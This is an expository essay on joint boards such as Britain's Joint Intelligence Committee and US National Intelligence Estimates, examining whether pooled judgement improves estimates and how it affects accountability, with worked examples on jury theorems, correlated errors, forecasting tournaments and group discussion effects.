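# Joint Boards of Agencies and AI Developers: Their Effect on Assessment and Accountability

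## What a joint board is and the two claims made about it

A joint board is a standing committee whose members belong to separate organisations and which issues judgements or decisions in a common name. Governments use such boards when several agencies each hold part of the evidence on a hard question. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) has done this work since 1936. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 2* (Jackson, Cormac and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of the committee's official history, describes it as a model for many other countries' intelligence services. Artificial intelligence raises similar questions. A developer knows how it trained a model, a security agency knows what an attacker would want from it, and an outside tester has less reason than the developer to hope for a clean result. This is why there is interest in having agencies and developers sit together to test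 models, write safety standards and handle incidents.

Supporters claim that a joint board judges better than a single assessor, while critics claim that it leaves nobody to hold to account when the judgement is wrong. Testing either claim requires first defining a joint board, a better judgement and accountability.

### Boards and their neighbours

Members of a joint board stay employed by their own organisations but put their names to a single text. For example, according to the UK Government's *National Intelligence Machinery*, the members of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) in 2006 were senior officials from seven departments, the heads of the three intelligence agencies and the chief of the committee's drafting staff. Several other arrangements resemble joint boards but work differently.

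A merged agency replaces the separate organisations. In 1964, for example, Britain combined the intelligence staffs of the army, navy and air force with a civilian bureau to form the Defence Intelligence Staff, under one chief. Under a lead agency, the other agencies continue to exist and give their views, but the lead agency decides in its own name. MI5, the domestic security service, has led national security work in Great Britain since 1992, though it coordinates with police and prosecutors on cases likely to reach court.

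In a data-sharing network, members exchange information but draw their own conclusions, much as the JIC's drafting staff trades material with its counterparts abroad. A panel of independent experts has members who represent no agency. The best-known American case is Team B, a group of outsiders who in 1976 wrote an analysis of Soviet strategic forces to compete with the one by government analysts. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) notes that most scholars regard the episode as politicised intelligence, so the panel was not free of politics even though its members were independent of the agencies.

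One British body falls between these types. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets the national threat level for international terrorism, draws its staff from 16 departments and agencies, according to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*. Its membership is as wide as that of most boards, but its head is accountable to the Director General of MI5, so there is one line of command. MI5 calls the model effective, though it is judging a centre it hosts. Still, the centre shows that an organisation can bring together many agencies' knowledge without making a committee responsible for the result.

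Boards also differ in what they do, and five jobs need separating:

- estimating, which means judging an uncertain matter, such as what a foreign government intends;
- testing, which means examining a product or system directly;
- setting standards for others to meet;
- investigating, which means establishing what happened and why;
- assigning action, which means deciding who must do what about a finding.

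Evidence about one of a board's jobs transfers poorly to another. Events eventually show, at least roughly, whether an estimate was right, but there is no equally clear test of a standard, whether a regulator writes it or AI developers write it for themselves, as some now plan to do. Many boards do several jobs at once. The Joint Intelligence Committee's official page, now closed, listed assessment, early warning, a part in setting priorities for intelligence collection, and oversight of analysts' skills, but not assigning action. Members had to tell their ministers and departments about assessments that seemed to call for action, but whether anyone then had a duty to act depended on arrangements outside the committee.

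### From a draft to a collective estimate

A collective estimate is a judgement about an uncertain matter issued in the name of the whole board. In the JIC system of 2006, the Assessments Staff, analysts on loan from various departments, wrote the first draft rather than the JIC's members. They drew on secret reports, diplomatic telegrams and open sources. The draft then went to a Current Intelligence Group, a meeting of working-level experts from the departments and agencies. The Iraq Inquiry recorded that, for Iraq between 2001 and 2003, these experts were the desk officers from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the intelligence agencies. The group challenged the draft, and the JIC, meeting at senior level, agreed the text before it went to ministers. Some urgent updates skipped this last step because the chief of the Assessments Staff could issue them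 on his own authority.

The basic arrangement remains. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that now includes the drafters, says it usually writes the assessments that the JIC reviews and endorses. Its head also chairs the JIC, and so leads both the drafters and the committee that approves their work. On the question of whose judgement the assessments represent, Sir John Scarlett, a former chairman, told the Iraq Inquiry that the chairman has no status separate from the committee and carries only its authority.

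The American counterpart is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most formal assessment that the US intelligence agencies produce together. Its procedure has more stages. Senior policymakers, including congressional leaders, usually request one, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, authorises it. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts in the Director's office, then writes terms of reference and sends them to the agencies for comment. These terms set the questions, who drafts each part and the timetable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the officer also picks the lead drafter, who may be an outside expert.

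Once a draft is written, the Council criticises it and agency representatives go through it line by line, as the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes. This stage, in which member organisations comment on a draft, bargain over it and approve it, is called coordination. It can take a long time. For an estimate on terrorist threats to the US homeland, the trade site OODA Loop reports that round tables on the terms of reference began in October 2006 and that a draft did not reach the coordination meetings until the following May. Finally, the heads of the agencies and the Director formally consider the estimate.

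Two differences from British practice matter here, and the first is the treatment of dissent. An American rule of the late 1940s, printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1945–1950, Emergence of the Intelligence Establishment*, required national intelligence to include either the agencies' official concurrence or "a statement of substantially differing opinions". The present law is less strict. *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes the statute as calling for alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", and these appear in the text or in footnotes. On the JIC, by contrast, members have often regarded disagreement as a failure, according to Jackson and colleagues.

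The other difference is that an NIE has one official's authority behind it in a way that a JIC assessment does not. Readers in Washington understand its conclusions to be the official position of the Director of National Intelligence. I think most readers of the procedure would still consider the NIE joint work, since the agency heads meet in formal session to consider the text, though a purist might classify it as the work of a lead agency that consults very thoroughly.

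### What counts as a better estimate

"Better" can mean at least three things here. Accuracy is how close the judgement came to what turned out to be true. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated board gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Coverage is whether the board addressed the questions that mattered, in time for someone to use the answers.

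A board can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. A forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten, and so announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Coverage is the easiest of the three to forget, since a board that wrote nothing about a coming war has made no forecast to score. Rory Cormac, one of the reviewers of the JIC's official history, lists the Berlin Blockade, the Korean War and the first Soviet nuclear weapon as events for which the committee was unprepared. The official historian, Michael Goodman, still judges its first twenty years a success, largely because of its work once a crisis had begun and its support for military planners. Another reviewer, Joshua Rovner, leans towards rating it "average". They agree on most of the facts but weigh the committee's tasks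 differently.

Agreement is separate from these qualities. The Joint Intelligence Organisation states that the JIC aims to give ministers "agreed assessments which are as insightful and accurate as possible". Departments that accept one account of a threat can plan together, but their agreement is not evidence that the account is true.

### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which the word is close to a compliment. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

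Under this definition, an official who publishes an account only when it suits her is not accountable, because she has no obligation to give one. A press release addressed to the general public does not qualify either, because it has no forum. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. In many countries, for example, audit offices can only expose waste, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

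Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one:

- Responsibility is the duty to do a task, or a person's part in how it turned out. An analyst who misread a photograph is responsible for the misreading even if no one ever asks her about it.
- Legal liability is exposure to a court's judgement under a law. Bovens treats accountability to courts as one type among several, and the least ambiguous, because detailed legal standards govern it. A minister who resigns after hostile questions in parliament has been accountable without being liable for anything.
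- Transparency supplies a forum with material. It is a precondition, and it falls short of accountability because openness alone does not oblige any particular body to examine what it finds.

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, so it also excludes consultation. Consulting every interested party before a decision may make the decision more legitimate, but it does not hold anyone to account for what they have done.

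The JIC of 2006 shows how a board can be less accountable than its members. Each intelligence agency had a minister who answered to Parliament for its work: the Home Secretary for MI5, and the Foreign Secretary for MI6 and GCHQ. A committee of parliamentarians also had a statutory remit to examine the three agencies' spending, administration and policy. That remit did not cover the JIC. The parliamentarians did examine its work and question its chairman, but they relied on the government's agreement to do so, which made the JIC's obligation to them informal.

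### The two arguments

The case for improvement has three premises.

1. The members know different things.
2. The procedure brings those differences into the estimate.
3. The resulting estimate is better than the best practicable single assessor would have produced.

In January 1945 the JIC's chairman and secretary took the optimistic view that even an experienced and well-staffed department risked nothing by taking its intelligence to "the anvil of discussion". But any of the premises behind this claim can fail. Members from different organisations may not know different things. A 2004 review by senior US intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that NIEs seldom brought in expertise beyond what the analytic offices already had, because the drafters were usually the analysts whose earlier papers the estimate drew on. Even when members do know different things,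 that knowledge may still be lost as they negotiate an agreed text. John McLaughlin, who ran the NIE process as deputy director of central intelligence, complained that negotiation watered judgements down.

The fair comparison in the last premise is with one competent organisation that has access to the same files and the authority to consult whom it likes, because beating the average member is easy and proves little. The word "practicable" also matters, because a government has to choose its assessor before the event, whereas afterwards someone can always find an analyst who was right.

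The case for diffusion also has three premises.

1. Sharing a judgement reduces each member's influence on it and each member's share of the blame.
2. Members therefore take less care, or leave action to one another.
3. Outsiders cannot restore individual accountability without harming the estimate.

The first premise, about influence, is almost a matter of arithmetic when a board votes, but less so when one well-informed member can sway the rest. Even a member who shaped the text can escape blame entirely if nobody outside can find out who argued for what, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. The next premise, that members who escape blame become careless, is a psychological claim, and professional pride or concern for an agency's reputation might keep them careful. The practical question depends on the last premise. If a parliament could publish each member's position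 without making members less candid, diffusion would be a record-keeping fault that is easy to fix. American footnotes are a partial attempt at this, since they can attribute a dissent to a particular agency.

Both conclusions can be true of the same board, because the first is about the quality of a text and the second is about a relationship between people and a forum. Supporters and critics often write as if one side must be wrong. Suppose the best single agency would miss ten of every hundred serious threats, and a board of six agencies misses seven. The board is an improvement, but if a parliamentary committee asks after each miss who misjudged the evidence, and every agency head truthfully replies that the wording was the board's, then no member has answered for any of the seven.

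The two arguments overlap because the critics' claim about carelessness bears on quality as well as blame. The figure of seven already includes any misses that occurred because members took less care when they shared the work. If that effect grew until the board missed eleven, diffusion would have cancelled the improvement, and a government would do better with the single agency on both counts. Finding out how large the effect is requires evidence about actual boards.

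Lord Butler's 2004 official review of British intelligence on weapons programmes roughly illustrates both conclusions. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, observes that the review compared the failure over Iraq with four loosely comparable cases that the same system had handled successfully, and that it treated the failure as a collective responsibility, without blaming individuals. The case is suggestive at most. Nobody knows how a single agency would have done on the same five problems, and Butler may have avoided blaming individuals as much because of the customs of British government as because of the committee's design.

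## When pooled judgements beat a single assessor

The case for joint boards assumes that members know different things and that pooling their judgements beats relying on the best practicable single assessor. Both premises can be tested. Simple mathematics shows when several judgements beat one, and researchers have scored teams, crowds and agencies on forecasts of real events.

### Majority votes

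In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority vote picks the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group that decides by majority between two options, such as guilt and innocence. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the simplest version all are equally likely to be right. The voters are also independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

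If three members each independently answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time, because this can happen in three ways, each with a 14.7 per cent chance. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine such members, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

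These figures depend heavily on how accurate the members are and whether they are equally skilled. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, as might happen on a question where the obvious reading is wrong, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of nine only 27 per cent. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 86.8 per cent of the time, which is better than either colleague but worse than the expert alone. With the same colleagues, the expert does better alone once her accuracy passes about 84.5 per cent.

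Independence is the condition that a board of agencies is most likely to break. Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that in courtrooms and many expert panels, members learn about the truth only through a shared body of evidence. Suppose that evidence is misleading one time in five, and each member interprets it correctly 80 per cent of the time. A single member is then right 68 per cent of the time, including the few cases where she misreads misleading evidence and reaches the right answer. A majority vote among nine members is right about 79 per cent of the time. Even with nine thousand members, the vote can't exceed 80 per cent, because it reproduces whatever the evidence suggests. Nine members with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would reach 87 per cent, and a larger group would do better still.

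Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue for a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. One might expect this tension in an intelligence agency. Analysts usually become more competent by reading the best available reports and getting criticism from good colleagues, but analysts who share the same reports and colleagues tend to make the same mistakes.

### Averages and the spread of estimates

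Boards that write estimates rarely count votes, and many of their questions have numerical answers. Suppose three agencies estimate that a country has 10, 20 and 60 missiles, and the true number is 25. Their errors are −15, −5 and 35. Squaring the errors, which penalises large misses much more than small ones, gives 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7.

Now average the estimates themselves. The result is 30, which is wrong by 5, for a squared error of 25. The improvement comes entirely from the disagreement among the agencies. Their estimates lie 20 below, 10 below and 30 above their own average, and the mean of those squared distances is 466.7. Subtract 466.7 from 491.7 and 25 remains. This holds for any set of numbers:

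squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. The proof takes one step. Write each agency's error as its distance from the group average plus the group average's distance from the truth, then square and average. The cross-terms vanish because distances from an average always sum to zero.

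Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. This holds regardless of the members' skill or whether their judgements are independent. But it doesn't guarantee that the average beats every member. In the missile example, the agency that said 20 was also wrong by 5, so the average only ties with it. A government that already knew which agency to trust on missiles would have gained nothing from asking the other two.

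Averaging may remove little of the error when every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the three agencies had estimated 50, 60 and 70, their average squared error would have been 1,291.7 and the spread 66.7, leaving a squared error of 1,225 for the pooled estimate. All three estimates would have been too high, so averaging them could not have brought the board close to 25.

A single extreme estimate can instead distort the average. If the estimate of 60 were 600, the average would jump to 210, while the middle estimate would stay at 20. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' answers with the true values and concluded that percentage errors have very fat tails, meaning that huge misses are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Averages of such errors stabilise slowly, if at all, as more errors are included. In these data, adding experts improved "statistical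 accuracy", which is close to what calibration measures, but worsened the average percentage error. A board might therefore prefer the middle estimate to the average on questions where members can be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How many assessors a board really has

Error correlation, written r, is the tendency of assessors to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. When r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and when r is 1, their errors are the same except for scale. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

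The simplest case gives a formula for that smaller number. Assume that n assessors are equally good, that none is biased on average, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The expected squared error of their average is then one assessor's expected squared error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent assessors the multiplier would be 1 / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of assessors:

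m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Sixteen agencies with a correlation of 0.1 count as 16 / 2.5, or 6.4, independent agencies. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9.

| Members on the board | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Three agencies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than sixteen with a correlation of 0.5, so the choice of members can matter more than their number. The last row shows the upper limit, 1 / r. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) discussed the same result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and explained that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little.

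*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that averaging the forecasts of more professional economists improves accuracy, but with sharply diminishing gains. It derives an exact expression relating this curve to the average size of the forecasters' errors and the average dependence between them. The formula above produces a curve with a similar general shape. At a correlation of 0.5, a second assessor cuts the expected squared error by 25 per cent, while going from eight assessors to sixteen cuts it by only another 3 per cent of the original amount. Each of those eight extra agencies still takes a seat on the board and a share of the time spent on the draft.

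Shared sources raise r. Each agency's error has one part that comes from a source they all use, such as one defector or one satellite photograph, and another that comes from its own reading. If the two parts have equal variance (the usual measure of scatter), r is 0.5. The parts from separate readings tend to cancel when the board averages its judgements, but the shared part stays in full however many agencies join. The common sources behind the 2002 estimates on Iraq raise this concern, which would apply equally to evaluators who run the same test suite on an AI model. Staffing can have a similar effect. The 2004 review of American estimates found that drafters often relied on their own earlier papers, which suggests that some boards reuse one analysis where they appear to combine several.

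The correlation can be high even when the members are good assessors. If each agency in the example reads the common source more carefully and cuts its private error to a quarter, r rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The sixteen agencies then count as only 1.2 assessors instead of 1.9, but each agency and the board as a whole are more accurate than before. The effective number measures how much a government gains by asking more agencies, and the gain is smaller here because each agency alone is already nearly as accurate as the board.

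The formula also leaves out bias. If every agency habitually overstates foreign missile programmes by 20 per cent, averaging keeps the whole overstatement. Looking for disagreement won't reveal either problem, since agencies that share a source will often agree for that reason. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. In his data, dependence between the experts' central estimates harmed statistical accuracy but went along with smaller percentage errors, which complicates the simple account of correlation.

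Correcting for overlap requires knowing where each opinion came from. *Combining Overlapping Information* considers a decision maker who believes experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information, and notes that the same problem applies to groups of experts seeking a consensus. A chairman in that position should ask which reports each member relied on before counting how many agree. To estimate r, a board would have to record each member's probability before the meeting and score it after the event, over many questions.

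### Teams and individuals in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, a university research group, did keep scores of this kind. It took part in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, in which five groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments the project ran during the tournament between September 2011 and April 2013. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed.

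In the first year the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to work in online teams of up to 25, where they could exchange news, reasons and criticism. The researchers also varied whether people received about 45 minutes of training, for example in using base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). In the second year they compared individuals and teams again, with at most 15 people per team.

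The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table gives average scores for people who had not taken the training module, grouped by when they made their forecasts.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
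|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On two-outcome questions, someone who always gave 61 per cent to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.30, and someone who always gave it 67 per cent would score about 0.22. In the first year, the gap between teams and individuals was small in the opening week and grew towards the end. That would be expected if members were finding different news and sharing it, though a table of averages can't establish that they were. Members who posted more comments were somewhat more accurate, and teams still had an advantage after the researchers controlled for how late and how often people forecast. The experiment therefore supports the premise that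 members can bring each other something useful.

The forecasting tournament gives less support to the claim that a board beats the best single assessor. The scores are averages over the forecasts of individual team members, who never had to agree on one figure, so they show that belonging to a team made people better forecasters, but not how well a text negotiated between the members would have done. The people working alone were typical volunteers, whereas a government would pick a competent agency with access to the full file. Team members had also received extra instruction in working as a group, which may explain some of their advantage. Nobody in the tournament represented a ministry with a stake in the answer.

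Teams could also be wrong together. One question was whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

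The project's most accurate forecasters raise a harder problem for supporters of joint boards. The researchers called the 60 best performers of the first year superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. In the second year they scored 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07 over the three periods, well ahead of the ordinary teams. They were selected for skill and worked with others like them, so the result doesn't isolate the value of pooling, but it does show that past scores can identify good forecasters before the next set of events. A government that kept such scores could pick a much stronger single assessor than one that chose by rank or reputation. Its joint board would have to beat that assessor, though the government could also use the scores to choose the board's members.

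How opinions are combined also matters. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the project's victory over the simple average of the crowd partly to better aggregation algorithms, along with training, elite teams and incentives for rigorous thinking. Those algorithms gave some forecasters more weight than others, which would be awkward for a committee of formally equal agencies. The project's best aggregation method also outperformed the intelligence community's forecasts, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of that gap to differences in how the two sides combined their forecasts. The paper corrects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent.

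### A prediction market and the agencies' reports

A test published in 2018 was closer to the work of a joint board. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which analysts used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and an event's share price served as the group's estimate of its probability. Thousands of people had joined, and several hundred traded regularly. Two researchers compared the market's prices with 41 analysis reports that appeared between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report reflected the consensus of analysts from several agencies, so the study compared two ways of pooling judgements.

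The reports stated their forecasts in words, so the researchers had to turn them into numbers. They drew 99 questions from the reports, 71 of them precisely worded, and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each report seemed to imply. No question received estimates from all five analysts, and 16 received only one. The researchers compared each estimate with the market price on the day the analyst gave it.

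On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcomes, and the probabilities readers inferred from the reports were 0.416 away. Market traders had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports appeared. The researchers checked whether this explained the gap and found that longer delays did not increase the market's lead. When readers adjusted their inferences for recent events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394. Neither method was well calibrated. The predicted event happened for 8 of the 24 inferred probabilities in the band around 70 per cent, and for 4 of the 15 market probabilities in the same band.

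The weak point is how readers turned the reports' words into probabilities. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' figures for the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. Each reader had also made a personal forecast before opening the report, which could have influenced how she interpreted it. In a later reanalysis of the same data, the correlation between readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports was 0.52. Reports also looked more accurate when their readers forecast well themselves, so a report's score depended partly on who read it.

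The reanalysis also used Brier scores to compare the market with the readers' own forecasts. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the market and the first forecasts of these five analysts, who had worked alone. After they read the reports, their revised forecasts were marginally more accurate than the market's. This weakens the claim that the crowd produced the market's advantage, but it does not show that the market and the lone analysts were equally accurate. On the original measure, the readers' first forecasts had an average error of 0.371, between those of the market and the reports. Traders could also choose which questions to bet on and when, while the agencies' analysts normally write on assigned topics.

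A cleaner trial, like the one the reanalysis proposes, would put the same questions to analysts working alone, small teams using ordinary methods and the market, all of whom would give explicit probabilities from the start. To test a joint board, a government would add one agency that could see the whole file and consult the others, then compare its figures with those the board agreed. The design is simple, but intelligence agencies rarely let researchers run such trials.

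## What discussion and agreed wording do to an estimate

An average needs only a number from each member, whereas a joint board also meets and agrees on a text. Supporters say this brings the members' different knowledge into the estimate. It matters most when no member alone has enough facts to reach the right answer, because a vote or an average would then repeat the mistake they all make.

### Facts that only one member knows

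In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that every member of a group knows favour a worse option, while facts scattered among the members favour a better one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Leans towards |
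|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

In a vote here, all three members would choose the wrong answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses a similar example, about a criminal suspect, to show that giving more weight to confident voters wouldn't help either. But if the three members read out everything they know, each hears four new facts for A and none for B.

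Stasser and Titus expected real groups to fall short of this, partly because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that all three know then has a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. On average, 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A come up, so A loses its lead. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which helps B further.

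To test this, the researchers asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. Some groups received full profiles. In the others, each student saw all of A's drawbacks but only two of his good points, although the group collectively had all the information. The experimenters warned all the students that other members might have different information, then took the profiles away before the discussion. With full profiles, 15 of 18 groups chose A. With divided information, only 7 of 38 did, and in all seven at least two members had favoured him from the start.

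The researchers also set up some of these groups to start out split between the two weaker candidates, hoping that argument would bring out more facts. The split groups chose A no more often than the rest. A lively dispute on a board may therefore reveal little of what its members privately know.

Students who had read the full profiles but not yet discussed them are comparable to a single assessor with the whole file. Of these students, 67 per cent preferred A, which is far better than the 18 per cent of groups with divided information, though not as good as the 83 per cent of groups with full information. In this experiment, giving everyone the full profiles improved the choice much more than discussion did.

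Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups generally talked longer and spent more of the discussion on what everyone knew, but didn't necessarily bring out more private facts. Conflicting aims don't seem to be the main cause. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members were given common preferences and paid for good choices, and the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

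Agencies have advantages that these students lacked. The JIC's drafters assemble material in writing before anyone meets, so the group can consider a fact even if nobody remembers it. But the drafters can include only what agencies hand over. If an agency withholds details to protect a source, the other agencies are in the same position as members X, Y and Z.

*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of decisions in three-person groups depended only on how much unshared information the members discussed. This suggests that a chairman would use a meeting better by asking each agency what it alone knows than by going round the table for conclusions. A chairman could also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, this produced better decisions than free discussion, but it increased personal conflict, and the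 benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly the wrong way.

### Early figures and the lead drafter

Members exchange conclusions as well as facts, and whoever speaks first or writes the draft can anchor the others, who then start from that member's figure and adjust too little. In the earlier example, three agencies estimate 10, 20 and 60 missiles when the true number is 25. Suppose one agency's figure goes into the draft and the other two each move halfway towards it.

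| Figure in the draft | Estimates after discussion | Average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no discussion | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 10, 15, 35 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 15, 20, 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 35, 40, 60 | 45 | 20 |
| None, all move halfway to the average | 20, 25, 45 | 30 | 5 |

Discussion halves the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, from 50 to 25, whichever agency drafts, even when the average ends up further from the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds, where people who see others' estimates move towards the more common values, and the group can then appear to agree on a figure far from the truth.

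Seeing other people's answers can still make individuals more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a game in which participants in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. Such gains are less useful to a board that issues a single figure, because every agency can move closer to the truth without changing the average, as in the last row of the table.

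Researchers disagree about whether this kind of influence helps or harms groups overall. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that it depends on how centralised the influence is and how the initial estimates are distributed. The missile example shows why both would matter. A dominant drafter pulls the group's average towards her figure. In the table, this corrects the estimate when her figure is 20, leaves an error of the same size when it is 10, and quadruples the error when it is 60. A board could limit this effect by collecting written estimates before it circulates a draft.

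### Groupthink and ordinary conformity

Irving Janis, the American psychologist who developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s, used the term for close-knit groups whose members want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. In his account, they suppress their own doubts, put pressure on anyone who voices one, and take silence for consent. People often use the term more loosely, for any group that agreed on something false.

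Ordinary conformity doesn't require a close-knit group. *A normative theory of luck* explains that people may keep a belief to themselves because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Self-interest can increase conformity, and *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links such incentives to worse group decisions. Shared false evidence is a separate problem, because it can mislead analysts who have never met.

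Private answers from before and after a meeting would help to distinguish shared error, conformity and groupthink. If every member already believed the false claim beforehand, the fault lies in the evidence or in how they all read it. A member who doubted the claim throughout and signed anyway has conformed. An investigator would also need signs that the group was cohesive and closed to alternatives before calling it groupthink. Investigators who have only the final text can't make these distinctions, which is a reason for caution when the inquiries into the 2002 Iraq estimates use the word "groupthink".

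Janis's theory of groupthink has only partly held up. He built it from case histories whose bad outcomes he already knew, and laboratory tests have given mixed results. They give more support to the idea that a leader does harm by announcing a preference early than to the idea that cohesion does harm, which was central to his account. A board of agencies that compete for budgets and defend their own departments isn't obviously a close-knit group, so ordinary conformity seems the more likely problem there.

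### Bargaining over a sentence

Members who don't conform have to negotiate over wording. In a hypothetical case, three agencies are judging whether a country will invade a disputed province within six months. The defence staff privately puts the chance at 70 per cent, the signals agency at 40 and the foreign ministry at 15.

1. The drafter writes that an invasion is "likely". The foreign ministry refuses to sign, since it believes the opposite.
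2. The ministry proposes "unlikely". The defence staff refuses, partly because it would look foolish if the invasion came.
3. The drafter replaces the probability with a statement about capability: the country "could invade with little warning". Nobody disputes this.
4. The ministry asks for a balancing clause about the country's "strong reasons to avoid war". The defence staff agrees that such reasons exist.

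The board has now agreed to say that the country could invade with little warning, though it has strong reasons to avoid war. The defence staff reads this as alarming and the ministry as reassuring. Both halves of the sentence are true, but it fits a 15 per cent chance of invasion as well as a 70 per cent chance, so the minister doesn't learn that her advisers' estimates are 55 points apart. Nobody can score the sentence afterwards either, because it is compatible with both war and peace.

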